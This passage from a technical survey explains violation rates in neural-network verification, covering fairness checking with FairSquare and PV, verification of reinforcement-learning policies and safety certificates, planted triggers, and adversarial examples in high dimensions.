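Reweighting is another option for a developer who has only uniform samples but knows the density. The developer weights each violating input by its density relative to uniform, then averages these weights over all runs to estimate the violation probability. Because a single input can now count up to c times, Hoeffding's formula requires c² times as many runs. For an error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, that means about 106,000 runs when c is 2 and 27 million when c is 32.

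### FairSquare and demographic parity

Weighted volumes suit fairness questions because how a program treats a population depends on who is in it. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) introduced a tool called FairSquare in *Quantifying Program Bias*. It takes one program that generates random people, called the population model, and another that makes a decision about each person. FairSquare uses a logic solver to find boxes that lie entirely inside the set of interest, and their total probability is a lower bound on the probability of the set. Doing the same for the complement gives an upper bound.

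In their example, a program hires applicants from the top five colleges, as well as those whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. The program never sees an applicant's ethnicity, but the population model makes the college rank of every applicant from a protected minority five places worse. FairSquare proved that the program hires minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for other applicants. After the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio was above 90%. The first result depends on the population model as well as the program. Without the five-place gap, ethnicity would not affect either input, so the original program would hire both groups at the same rate.

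VeriFair, which Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), uses sampling to answer the same kind of question. To study one group, it draws people from the whole population and discards those outside the group. This is simple but wasteful for small groups, since VeriFair discards 99% of its draws if one person in 100 belongs to the group. FairSquare has the stronger guarantee that it never answers incorrectly, but Bastani and his colleagues set VeriFair's error parameters so low that they expected the possibility of error to have almost no effect on its answers.

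PV handles fairness as one case of a more general problem. It tries to prove or disprove

f(p1, …, pv) ≥ 0, where pi = P(gi(x, N(x)) ≥ 0)

Each gi describes an event involving the input and the output, and f combines the probabilities of these events. Both gi and f can use linear functions, multiplication, division and functions that only rise or only fall. For example, to limit a single violation probability p to 1%, a developer would set f to 0.01 − p.

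Demographic parity takes four probabilities. It requires a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision to be at least a fraction γ of the advantaged group's chance, and γ is often 0.8. Let p1 be the probability that a person is disadvantaged and receives a "yes", and p2 the probability that a person is disadvantaged. Let p3 and p4 be the corresponding probabilities for the advantaged group. The condition is then

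(p1 · p4) / (p2 · p3) − γ ≥ 0

PV computes lower and upper bounds on each probability and combines them with interval arithmetic. Suppose the two groups are equally large, p1 lies between 0.20 and 0.22, and p3 lies between 0.24 and 0.26. The ratio is then between 0.77 and 0.92, so it may or may not reach 0.8. If further splitting narrows p1 to between 0.208 and 0.212 and p3 to between 0.248 and 0.252, the ratio is at least 0.825 and the network passes. If the ratio is exactly 0.8, PV might never reach a verdict, because the bounds could keep narrowing around 0.8 forever.

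Boetius and colleagues compared PV with FairSquare on FairSquare's own benchmark, which checks two fairness conditions on three tiny neural networks under three population models. PV solved four more problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44.

### The MiniACSIncome benchmark

Because the networks in that benchmark have only one or two hidden units, Boetius and colleagues created a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the verifier checks demographic parity between the sexes. The eight versions use one to eight input variables, including age, education and weekly working hours. The main networks have a single layer of ten units, and a Bayesian network fitted to the data supplies the input distribution.

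This benchmark shows why uniform weights can be misleading. The eight variables have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, about seven times the population of the United States. Most combinations therefore describe nobody in the country, but a uniform distribution would give each the same weight as one that describes many people.

Since every variable is discrete, a program can also solve the problem by running the network on every combination and adding up the probabilities. This method was faster than PV with up to three variables and slower with more. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, PV solved each version with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but did not finish the eight-variable version within an hour.

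With four variables, PV's running time barely changed as networks grew to 10,000 units in one layer or to ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues found this surprising, but pointed out that a larger network doesn't necessarily have a more complicated decision boundary. Larger networks were also no better at this task, so the result may not hold for problems that need them.

### Where the distribution comes from

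Before deployment, engineers can write an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will meet and how often each will occur. They usually have to guess the frequency of rare situations, which may be the ones where violations occur. After deployment, logged data can replace the guesses, but only for situations the system has already met.

Researchers can also fit a model to the data. Morettin and colleagues used a density estimation tree, which divides the input space into cells and gives each one a constant density. They fitted it to 10,000 synthetic records and used it to track an income classifier's demographic parity during training. In one version of the data, where women had lower hourly wages, demographic parity fell sharply as the classifier's accuracy improved, even though sex was not one of its inputs.

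In the same study, they tested whether the predictions always moved in the right direction when one input increased. They used a uniform distribution because this condition should hold whatever the population looks like. In the version without the wage penalty, the condition failed for one of the inputs in about 20% of the input domain. Uniform weights are reasonable when a requirement must hold everywhere and the developer wants to know how much of the domain breaks it.

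For a controller, the relevant inputs are the states it visits, and these depend on its decisions. In the running example, a controller that keeps x1 below 1/2 never reaches an input that violates the property. If a developer retrains the controller, the new version may visit different states, in which case a probability calculated from the old logs no longer applies.

### Errors in the assumed distribution

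PV's bounds, which Boetius and colleagues describe as absolutely certain, are certain only for the input distribution they supply. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the assumed and true distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The violating inputs form one such set, so certified bounds of ℓ and u become ℓ − τ and u + τ under the true distribution. If a developer assumes uniform inputs in the running example but x1 really has density 2·x1, τ is 25 percentage points and the error in the violation probability is 20.8 points.

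Adding τ matters most when the certified probability is small. If a tool certifies a violation probability of at most 0.01% and τ is one percentage point, the true probability could be as high as 1.01%. A limit on the ratio of the true density to the assumed one is more useful here. If that ratio is never above 2, the true probability is at most 0.02%. The earlier bound for violation rates is the special case in which the assumed distribution is uniform. But logs rarely support a limit on the ratio in parts of the region where they contain no data.

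Even for one input variable, a developer needs about 26,500 independent logged values to estimate its distribution function to within one percentage point everywhere with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number for estimating the violation probability directly, by running the network on logged inputs. If the developer didn't train the network on those inputs, the direct test is simpler and avoids errors from the fitted model. A fitted model is more useful when the developer wants to change the assumptions or see which cells contribute most to the risk.

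We can also bound the violation probability over a whole family of distributions. FairSquare's benchmark uses three population models, which tests how sensitive the answer is to the choice of model but does not cover the cases in between. But if the real population is an unknown mixture of several known ones, its violation probability lies between the lowest and highest results for those populations, because the probability of a fixed set under a mixture is a weighted average of its probabilities under the components.

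With a map of cells, a developer can assume even less about the input distribution. Suppose the developer knows only that x1 is above 3/4 between 5% and 8% of the time, and between 1/2 and 3/4 another 10% to 15% of the time. Every input in the first range violates the property, inputs in the second may or may not, and all others are safe. The violation probability is therefore between 5% and 23%, regardless of how x2 is distributed or how x1 is distributed within each range.

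## Violation rates for choosing and training control policies

A control policy chooses a machine's next action based on what the machine currently observes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error. The network acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward.

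A property for a policy describes a situation and names an action that the policy must not choose there. In the ProVe paper, Corsi and colleagues use the example of a drone with four distance sensors, whose readings are scaled so that 1 means at least a metre of free space. If the sensor on the right reads at most 0.07 and the other three read more, the drone must prefer turning left to turning right. The violation rate is the share of such readings for which the policy prefers to turn right. Properties like this cover so many situations that trained policies rarely satisfy them in every one.

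### How reward can hide collisions

Researchers usually compare policies by total reward or by how often they complete the task. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) argued in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* that total reward gives too little information about safety.

The reward in a robot navigation study shows why. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. If d_t is the distance to the target after step t, each step earned 3·(d_(t−1) − d_t) − 0.001. The robot also received 1 for reaching the target or −1 for hitting an obstacle. Over T steps, the distances in between cancel out:

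total reward = 3·(d_0 − d_T) − 0.001·T ± 1

Suppose the robot starts at a distance of 2. Ignoring the small time penalty, it earns 7 for reaching the target and 3.5 for a collision at a distance of 0.5. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise collides at that distance earns 6.965 on average, while one that succeeds 96% of the time earns 6.86. The second policy collides four times as often, but its average reward is only 1.5% lower.

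Counting collisions would reveal this difference only in situations that came up during the test. A robot may never hit an obstacle slightly to its left because the test arena had none there. A violation rate covers every situation in the property's region, including those the robot has never encountered.

### Selecting from a pool of trained policies

Amir and colleagues used verification to choose among 780 policies. They ran three training algorithms with 52 random seeds each and kept five versions per seed from different stages of training. Every policy had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one over another.

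The networks have two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. Seven of the nine inputs are laser distance readings, and the other two give the direction and distance to the target. The outputs score moving forward, turning left and turning right. Because turning leaves the robot in place, only moving forward can cause a collision. The three collision properties cover an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. In each case, the robot must not move forward if another direction is free.

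The researchers also looked for policies that get stuck in loops or are too cautious. They used a decision verifier to rule policies out, then confirmed on a physical robot that the flagged policies misbehaved. A yes-or-no filter is enough if some policies pass every check, but if none does, the developer needs violation rates to choose among them.

When a developer chooses the policy with the lowest estimated violation rate, that estimate tends to be too low. Suppose all 780 policies have a true violation rate of 1%, and the developer tests each one on its own 10,000 random inputs. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.7% by chance. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen policy again on fresh inputs.

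### Ranking the ACAS Xu networks

Marzari and colleagues proposed ranking models as one use for a count, but their results for φ2 on ACAS Xu do not put any two networks in order. The 34 intervals they computed with CountingProVe all contain the range from 2.35%, the highest lower bound (network 2.7), to 2.50%, the lowest upper bound (network 3.2). The results are therefore consistent with every network having the same violation rate, such as 2.4%.

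The only exception is network 3.3, which α,β-CROWN proved safe. It ranks ahead of the 32 networks whose lower bounds are above zero.

Longer runs with better cuts would help only up to a point. Even with perfect median cuts, the safety margin β makes the intervals so wide that two of them overlap unless their rates differ by more than 2^β − 1, which is 1.4 percentage points at the paper's setting of β = 0.02. Most of the φ2 rates are probably closer together than that. A ranking also needs all 68 bounds to be correct at once, which is guaranteed with only about 47% confidence.

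Plain sampling is precise enough. The next table shows how far apart two rates near 2.5% must be for their intervals not to overlap. In the sampling rows, the intervals hold jointly for 34 networks with 99% confidence, and the times assume 0.6 seconds per million inputs, the speed measured on network 2.1.

| Method | Gap needed (percentage points) | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe with perfect cuts | 1.4 | about 4 hours |
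| 10,000 random inputs | 1.1 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 million random inputs | 0.11 | 0.6 seconds |
| 100 million random inputs | 0.011 | about 1 minute |

The earlier estimates from a million random inputs gave a clear order for five of the networks. From lowest to highest violation rate, they are networks 4.9, 2.1, 4.3, 5.8 and 2.7. The exact counts for three of them agree with this order. Certified bounds from branch and bound can also rank networks if the tool runs until the intervals no longer overlap.

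A developer can compare similar networks with fewer runs by testing them on the same inputs. Suppose two networks violate a property on 2.5% and 2.4% of inputs, and the first violates it on every input where the second does. Estimating each rate separately would take about 750,000 runs per network to get confidence intervals that don't overlap, at a joint confidence of 99%. Running both networks on the same 10,000 inputs would produce about ten on which they disagree, and only the first network would violate the property on those inputs. If the networks had equal rates, the chance that the same network would commit the violation in all ten disagreements is 0.2%.

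Even a perfect ranking on φ2 would not identify the safest network, because violations of φ2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

### Violation rates as a penalty in training

Marzari and colleagues also suggest minimising the violation count during training, but leave this to future work. CountingProVe would be too slow for it. At four hours per count, measuring an ACAS Xu network after each of 1,000 updates would take more than five months. They do cite earlier work on robot navigation, on land and on water, that uses formal analysis results as a training signal.

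One way to build such a training loop is to estimate the violation rate only around the states that the policy visits:

1. Run the policy for one step and record the state.
2. If the state is in or near a property's region, draw random inputs from a small box around it and find the share that violates the property.
3. Multiply this share by a weight λ and subtract the result from the reward.
4. Update the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

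The local violation rate can give a warning before a violation occurs. In the running example, the input (0.74, 0.5) gives y = 0.48, which is just within the limit, so a penalty based only on this output would be zero. But in a box that extends 0.05 from the input in every direction, all the inputs with x1 above 0.75 violate the property, so the local violation rate is 40%.

However, the policy can reduce this penalty either by learning a better action for the dangerous situation or by learning to avoid the situation, which leaves the bad action unchanged. Avoidance may make collisions rarer while hardly changing the violation rate over the whole region. The bad action would then reappear if a disturbance pushed the robot back into the situation.

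The weight λ is also hard to choose. Suppose a trainer can change the running example only by multiplying its output by a number a, and the reward is the average output over the unit square. Lowering a reduces both the reward and the violation rate:

| Multiplier a | Average output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 31.25% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 19.4% |
| 0.612 | 0.204 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0% |

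If the trainer maximises the average output minus λ times the violation rate, the best choice is a = 1 when λ is below 8/15 and a = 0.5 when it is above. No value of λ makes either of the middle rows the best choice. A developer who can accept a violation rate of 10% would do better to set that as a limit and maximise the average output subject to it. Real policies have many more weights to adjust, but their best settings can also jump suddenly as λ changes.

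### Collecting properties during training

Someone has to write the properties that a penalty uses. Corsi and colleagues point out that precise properties may require deep knowledge of the environment, and that forcing an agent to obey strict ones can make the final policy worse. Instead of relying on hand-written properties, one of the navigation papers that Marzari and colleagues cite collects properties online and refines them. In a simple version, whenever the robot crashes, the trainer records the sensor readings and the action, draws a box around the readings, and forbids that action inside the box.

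If the box is too small, the property describes little more than a single crash, but if it is too large, the property forbids the action in situations where the action is safe.

Violation rates from different stages of training are also hard to compare when the list of properties grows. Suppose a policy violates its first property on 10% of that property's region, and the trainer then adds a second property with a separate region of the same size, where the policy fails on 50%. The combined rate rises to 30% although the policy has not changed. To measure progress, the developer should test every saved version of the policy against the same final list.

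The term "violation rate" can be confusing when there are several properties. *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (2021), which evaluates its policies with ProVe, defines it as the percentage of properties that a policy violates. A policy that breaks one of four properties on a tiny part of that property's input region would score 25% by this definition, but close to zero if the rate measured the share of inputs.

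### Training on enumerated regions

A list of violating regions can supply new training examples. In their paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues say one reason to compute such a list is to retrain the network to patch unsafe areas. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that the regions could show where to collect more data.

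Speed matters because the regions change whenever the network does. In the survey's comparison on the VCAS aircraft networks, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while RF-ProVe's approximation took 0.3 seconds. At those speeds, 100 runs would take about a week with the exact method and half a minute with RF-ProVe.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, tested this approach on a safety certificate, a second network that marks out states from which a given controller stays safe. The certificate assigns a number V(x) to each state x, and its certified region contains the states where V(x) is at most zero. Two conditions must hold for every state in that region:

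- The state itself is safe.
- After one step under the controller, the system is still in the certified region.

Together, these conditions keep the system safe forever, because each step leads to another state where they hold. A violating input is a state in the certified region where either condition fails.

The training loop uses a method based on RF-ProVe to find boxes that contain many violating states. It draws random states from these boxes, checks each one directly, and trains the certificate on those that are violations. When it stops finding violations, a formal verifier checks the whole state space. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training continues from there. Errors in the boxes can slow training but can't make a false certificate pass the final check.

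The researchers compared this method with one that finds individual violating states by following the network's gradients. The table shows how much of the truly safe starting region each certificate covered, averaged over three random seeds:

| Task | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
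| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Small racing car | no certificate | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Cart pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Clement and colleagues claim in their abstract that the certified regions were larger on every benchmark, but the region for the cart pole was slightly smaller. They explain that the cart pole's violating set has curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly. The small gain on the unicycle was within the variation between seeds. The large gains were on the robot arm and the racing car.

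The time savings are less certain than the averages suggest. The reported spread for the robot arm implies that one run took more than five hours, which accounts for most of the average gradient-search time there. So the stated limit of 150 minutes can't have applied to a run's total time.

A separate test compared enumeration with plain random sampling as the source of violating states for training. On the pendulum, training took 1,934 steps with sampling and 1,563 with enumeration. On the robot arm, which has six state variables, training with sampling produced no certificate in 5,000 steps, while training with enumeration produced one after 2,129. Random sampling measures the violation rate well, but it finds few examples to train on when violations are rare.

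Clement and colleagues then used the racing car's certificate as a shield. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and switches to a backup controller if that state would be outside the certified region. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the car crashed every time under the normal controller, four times under the backup controller, and never with the shield. The shield intervened in 58% of steps on average and could also brake, so the certificate may not explain all of the improvement. With only five crash-free runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true crash rate is 45%. The formal guarantee assumes that the network model used in verification exactly matches the car's behaviour under the backup controller.

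A control barrier function is another kind of certificate that keeps a system inside a safe set. The survey lists a 2025 method that combines online barrier functions with enumerated regions and gives probabilistic guarantees over several steps. It is the only entry in the survey's comparison table that both enumerates regions and covers more than one step.

### Situations that never occur

Because a violation rate weights all inputs equally, it can depend on situations that the robot never encounters. Amir and colleagues justify using all sensor readings by arguing that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. This justifies requiring a proof for the whole region, but it does not make all readings equally likely. For example, when a robot faces one long, straight wall, all seven laser readings depend only on the wall's distance and direction, so such readings have zero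 volume in the input space and do not affect the violation rate.

Corsi and colleagues say the violation rate overestimates the probability that a property fails in real use. This is true only if the policy visits violating inputs less often than uniform sampling would.

The problem is worse for recurrent policies, which store information about earlier observations in a list of numbers called the hidden state. The same sensor reading can lead to different actions depending on the hidden state, and most hidden states can't result from any real sequence of events. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) train a classifier to recognise the feasible hidden states. Their method, RNN-ProVe, draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and measures the violation rate among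 the rest.

They tested it on policies that navigate a grid with obstacles:

| Grid | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe | Baseline with bounds | Time, RNN-ProVe | Time, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.43% | 0.03 s | 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% | 0.02 s | 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | unknown | 0.02 s | over 45 min |

On the smallest grid, the researchers could also identify the feasible hidden states exactly, and the violation rate over those states was 1.44%. Uniform sampling was wrong by a factor of about 17, almost entirely because it included infeasible hidden states. When these are removed, the 8 × 8 grid has the highest violation rate instead of the 4 × 4 grid. The policies for the 8 × 8 grid had performed well in training, and Marzari and Marchesini note that average reward did not reveal their failures near obstacles.

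The stated error limits are harder to rely on. The theorem measures violations as a share of all hidden states, but the table gives them as a share of the states the classifier accepts. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the draws and had an error rate of 1.64%. If that error rate applied to uniform draws and every error was a wrong acceptance, about 13% of the accepted states would be infeasible. This could badly distort an estimated violation rate of 0.79%. RNN-ProVe weights all feasible hidden states equally, so its result is still not the probability of a violation in use.

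### Harm that takes more than one step

Most properties in this field concern a single decision. A policy that always turns left would satisfy all three of the robot's collision properties, because each forbids only moving forward, but it would never reach the target. Amir and colleagues show a less obvious failure, in which the robot alternates between turning right and turning left forever. Neither turn violates a collision property, so they had to verify several decisions in sequence to detect the loop.

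An action that looks safe can also cause harm later, such as entering a narrow dead end or gaining too much speed to stop in time. Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that small errors can build up over many steps even when each decision passes a local check. Only three of the methods in their comparison table cover more than one step, and they found no standard benchmark for such methods.

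In principle, a developer can count violations over several steps by treating the starting state as the input and the whole sequence of decisions as one large network. This requires a model of how the environment responds. Ten decisions by the navigation policy involve 320 ReLU units, plus any units needed for the environment, and linear relaxations usually become looser with each step. Sampling is much easier, since the developer can simulate complete runs and count how many end in a crash. This gives a crash rate over starting states, which is closer to what most users want to know.

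Safety certificates remove the need to simulate long sequences because their second condition covers only one step. But that condition has to hold everywhere in the certified region. Suppose it fails for 0.1% of the states there, and the system has an independent 0.1% chance of being in one of them at each step. After 1,000 steps, the chance that the system has left the region is 63%. Reducing the violation rate is useful during training, but the certificate guarantees permanent safety only if the final check returns UNSAT.

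### When the measure becomes the target

Training against a violation rate makes the rate less useful as evidence of safety. If the trainer uses the same sample of inputs throughout, the policy can learn to behave well on those inputs and badly on inputs between them. Fresh samples or a formal verifier would detect this. The final verification by Clement and colleagues can detect it because it doesn't depend on the inputs used in training.

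Testing on fresh samples can't reveal a weakness in the property itself. In the drone example, the property applies when the obstacle on the right is at most 0.07 metres away. A policy could learn to turn left at 0.07 metres and turn right at 0.071. Its violation rate would be zero, but the drone would have almost no margin for error. The developer could check for this behaviour with a second property that uses a larger distance and plays no part in training.

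Evidence from physical tests depends even less on the chosen properties. Amir and colleagues tested their selected and rejected policies on a real robot, and Clement and colleagues drove their shielded car on a track it had not encountered. Such tests cover few situations, but they can expose mistakes in the property, the sensors or the model of the environment that a violation rate would not reveal.

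## What a small violating fraction does and does not show

Suppose a network violates its property on one input in a million. This rate supports the claim that violations will be rare in use, though that claim weakens as the number of inputs grows. It does not show that violations are hard to find, far from any ordinary input or mostly harmless.

### Repeated use

If a network violates the property on one in a million inputs, and the inputs it receives in use follow the distribution used to calculate that rate, each input has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so it violates the property 0.86 times a day on average, or about 315 times a year. If the inputs are also independent, the chance of at least one violation on a given day is 58%.

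To keep the chance of any violation in a year at 1%, the violation probability would have to be about 3 in 100 billion. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 99% confidence takes about 145 billion runs without a violation. These runs would take about a day on a network the size of ACAS Xu, at the speed measured earlier, and almost 14 years on the large image classifiers that Baluta and colleagues tested.

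Successive inputs to a controller are rarely independent, because the situation changes little between decisions. In the running example, if x2 stays at 1/2 while x1 moves steadily from 0 to 1 and back, taking 1,000 steps each way, the property fails on 25% of the steps. All 500 violations in each cycle are consecutive.

This clustering doesn't change the average number of violations. If the one-in-a-million violations come in runs of 100, the controller has a ten-second episode about once every 116 days instead of an isolated violation on most days. A drone can often recover from a wrong command that lasts a tenth of a second, but it may not recover from ten seconds of wrong commands. But if a single violation is enough to cause the damage, clustering makes damage less frequent.

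Clustering also weakens the evidence from logged data. A million decisions at ten per second cover about 28 hours. If none of them violates the property and the inputs are independent, the violation probability is below 0.0005% at 99% confidence. But if the situation changes only every ten seconds, the log contains about 10,000 separate situations, and the bound rises to about 0.05%.

Identical copies of a network fail on the same inputs, so a second copy adds nothing as a backup if it receives the same readings. If 10,000 machines run the same network, an unusual condition that affects all of them, such as a sandstorm, could cause many violations at once.

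### Random search and deliberate attack

If one input in a million violates the property, random search needs a million attempts on average to find a violation. On a small network, that takes less than a second, so such a low rate gives little protection even against random search.

An attacker who can compute the network's gradient needs far fewer attempts, because the gradient points in the direction that raises the output fastest. Suppose the running example forbade only outputs above 0.999998, which gives a violation rate of one in a million. In the right triangle, the gradient points straight to the right, and a long enough step that way reaches the edge of the square, where the output y is 1. In the bottom and top triangles, it points towards the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1), where y is also 1. One step therefore finds a violation from three quarters of all starting points. In the left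 triangle, the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has to start again elsewhere.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same gap in a trained network. They trained a ReLU network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts its error rate below about one in 4 million at 99% confidence. A gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

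The paper also reports results for a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies within a known range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside that range, but testing on another 20 million random points found no errors. The paper estimates the error rate as 10^−20 in one place and 10^−11 in another. Both rates are far too small to measure by sampling, but the coefficients show that errors exist.

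Image classifiers show a similar contrast at much higher rates. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. A normally trained network kept its correct answer under 97.64% of small random changes. Training on noisy images raised this to 99.12%. Both networks scored 0% against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

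An attacker who controls the input also chooses its distribution, and can put all the probability on violating inputs. The probability of a violation can then be 100% for any violating fraction above zero. How close an attacker can get depends on which inputs they can supply and how much they know about the network.

### Planted triggers

Someone who trains or supplies a network can plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the network misbehave whenever it appears in the input. If the trigger consists of eight particular pixels with exact 8-bit values, a uniformly random image contains it with probability about 5 × 10^−20. At a million images per second, random testing would take about 585,000 years on average to find it, so a sampled violation rate would look the same with or without the trigger.

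Gradient search can fail too, because the network's output may not respond to the trigger until most of the pattern is present. A sound and complete verifier's guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the violating set, so it would find the trigger if it finished and the property's region included inputs with the pattern. Many robustness properties cover only slight changes to a given picture, which would exclude a conspicuous pattern.

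Szász and colleagues' triggers depend on the computer that runs the network, not on the input, so even a proof that the violating fraction is zero in exact arithmetic would not rule them out. The researchers mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy, because its rounding error has a known limit that a verifier can account for. For planted behaviour in general, a developer also needs to know who trained the network and who could have changed it since.

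### Distance in high dimensions

When a network has only two or three input variables, a very small violating set can lie well away from most inputs, but with thousands of variables it can be close to nearly all of them.

Suppose an input's coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, and the input violates the property when its first coordinate is above 4.75. The probability of a violation is then one in a million, and the nearest violation is 4.75 from the centre, however many coordinates there are. But a typical input is farther from the centre when there are more coordinates. In two dimensions, its distance averages about 1.3, so the nearest violation is much farther out than a typical input. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the average is about 55, so the nearest violation is more than ten times closer to the centre than a typical input.

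Making the half-space less probable moves it surprisingly little:

| Probability of the half-space | Distance from the centre | Typical distance in 3,072 dimensions, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 24 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 12 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 9 |
| One in a trillion | 7.03 | 8 |

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to connect two kinds of failure in image classifiers. One is error under random noise. The other is the adversarial example, an image that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a mistake. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes a mistake with probability μ, and the mistakes fill a half-space, the distance from the clean image to the nearest mistake is

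d = −σ · Φ^−1(μ)

where Φ^−1 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.1 and μ at 1%, d is 0.23, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the clean one. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each colour value by about one level out of 255. The noise typically alters each by about 25 levels. If the error rate under noise fell to one in a million, the even change would still be only about two levels.

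The formula is exact for linear classifiers, and the researchers checked how well it describes neural networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used gradient search to find a nearby mistake. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the results were close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one kind of mistake can be much larger than the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind.

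The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to violating sets of every shape, but it bounds the distance from a typical noisy image, not from the clean one. For any set with probability μ below 1/2, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ^−1(μ) of it. The clean image can be much farther away. In the standard Gaussian example, if the violating set consisted of all points more than 58.8 from the centre, its probability would again be about one in a million. The centre would be 58.8 from the set, but a typical random point would be only about 3.4 from it.

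For their spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar result that holds for any kind of classifier. For an error rate of one in a million in 500 dimensions, their formula gives an average distance to the nearest error of at most about 0.21. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to roughly 10^−21.

These findings raised the question of whether every image classifier must have adversarial examples. The answer depends on how natural images are distributed, which is not known exactly. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect from samples of real images and concluded that geometry of this kind is not the only cause of adversarial examples. With an improved estimate, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) calculated in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that an imperfect classifier could in theory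 resist changes of up to 8/255 per colour value on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images, up from an earlier estimate of about 82%. They didn't build such a classifier, but the result suggests that today's networks are more fragile than the distribution of images requires. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small part of the input space.

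A nearby violation may also be an input that never arises naturally. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a synthetic image task with a known correct answer for every input. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, but adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Errors on unnatural inputs can still matter because an attacker can use them, and the errors on Gilmer's spheres were all valid inputs.

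Error under noise is therefore most useful as a warning. Ford and colleagues argue that if noise causes mistakes at a measurable rate, the network is not secure against attackers. They tested several published defences that had already failed against stronger attacks and found that none improved performance under noise. A low error rate under noise is weaker evidence that a network is secure, as the *PRBench* networks show.

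### Severity

A violation rate counts a slight overshoot and a severe one equally. In the running example, y exceeds 1/2 on 31.25% of the square, 0.75 on 14.1% and 0.9 on 5.25%. Reporting all three rates takes little extra work and shows how serious the violations are.

A network with a smaller violating fraction can do more harm if its violations are more severe. Suppose one braking controller violates its property on 1% of inputs by braking slightly late, and another on 0.01% by accelerating. If accelerating does a thousand times as much harm as braking late, the second controller does ten times as much harm on average, even though its violating fraction is a hundred times smaller.

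Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, build levels of severity into verification. An analyst first groups the possible outputs. In their example, a robot reads road signs, and the group of critical signs includes "stop" and "yield" but not a 50 mph sign. The verifier computes a range for each output score over the input region. If the range for "stop" is 1 to 3 and the range for "yield" is 2 to 4, the verifier can't determine which sign the network will report. An ordinary verifier would then have to split the region or return "unknown". If every other score is lower, the new method can stop there and report the network as "abstract safe", because both signs are in the critical group.

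In the worst case, this takes no more computation than the ordinary problem. The researchers also used the levels to rank attacks on a simulated robot that works with people. A developer could apply the idea to counting by calculating a separate violation rate for each level.

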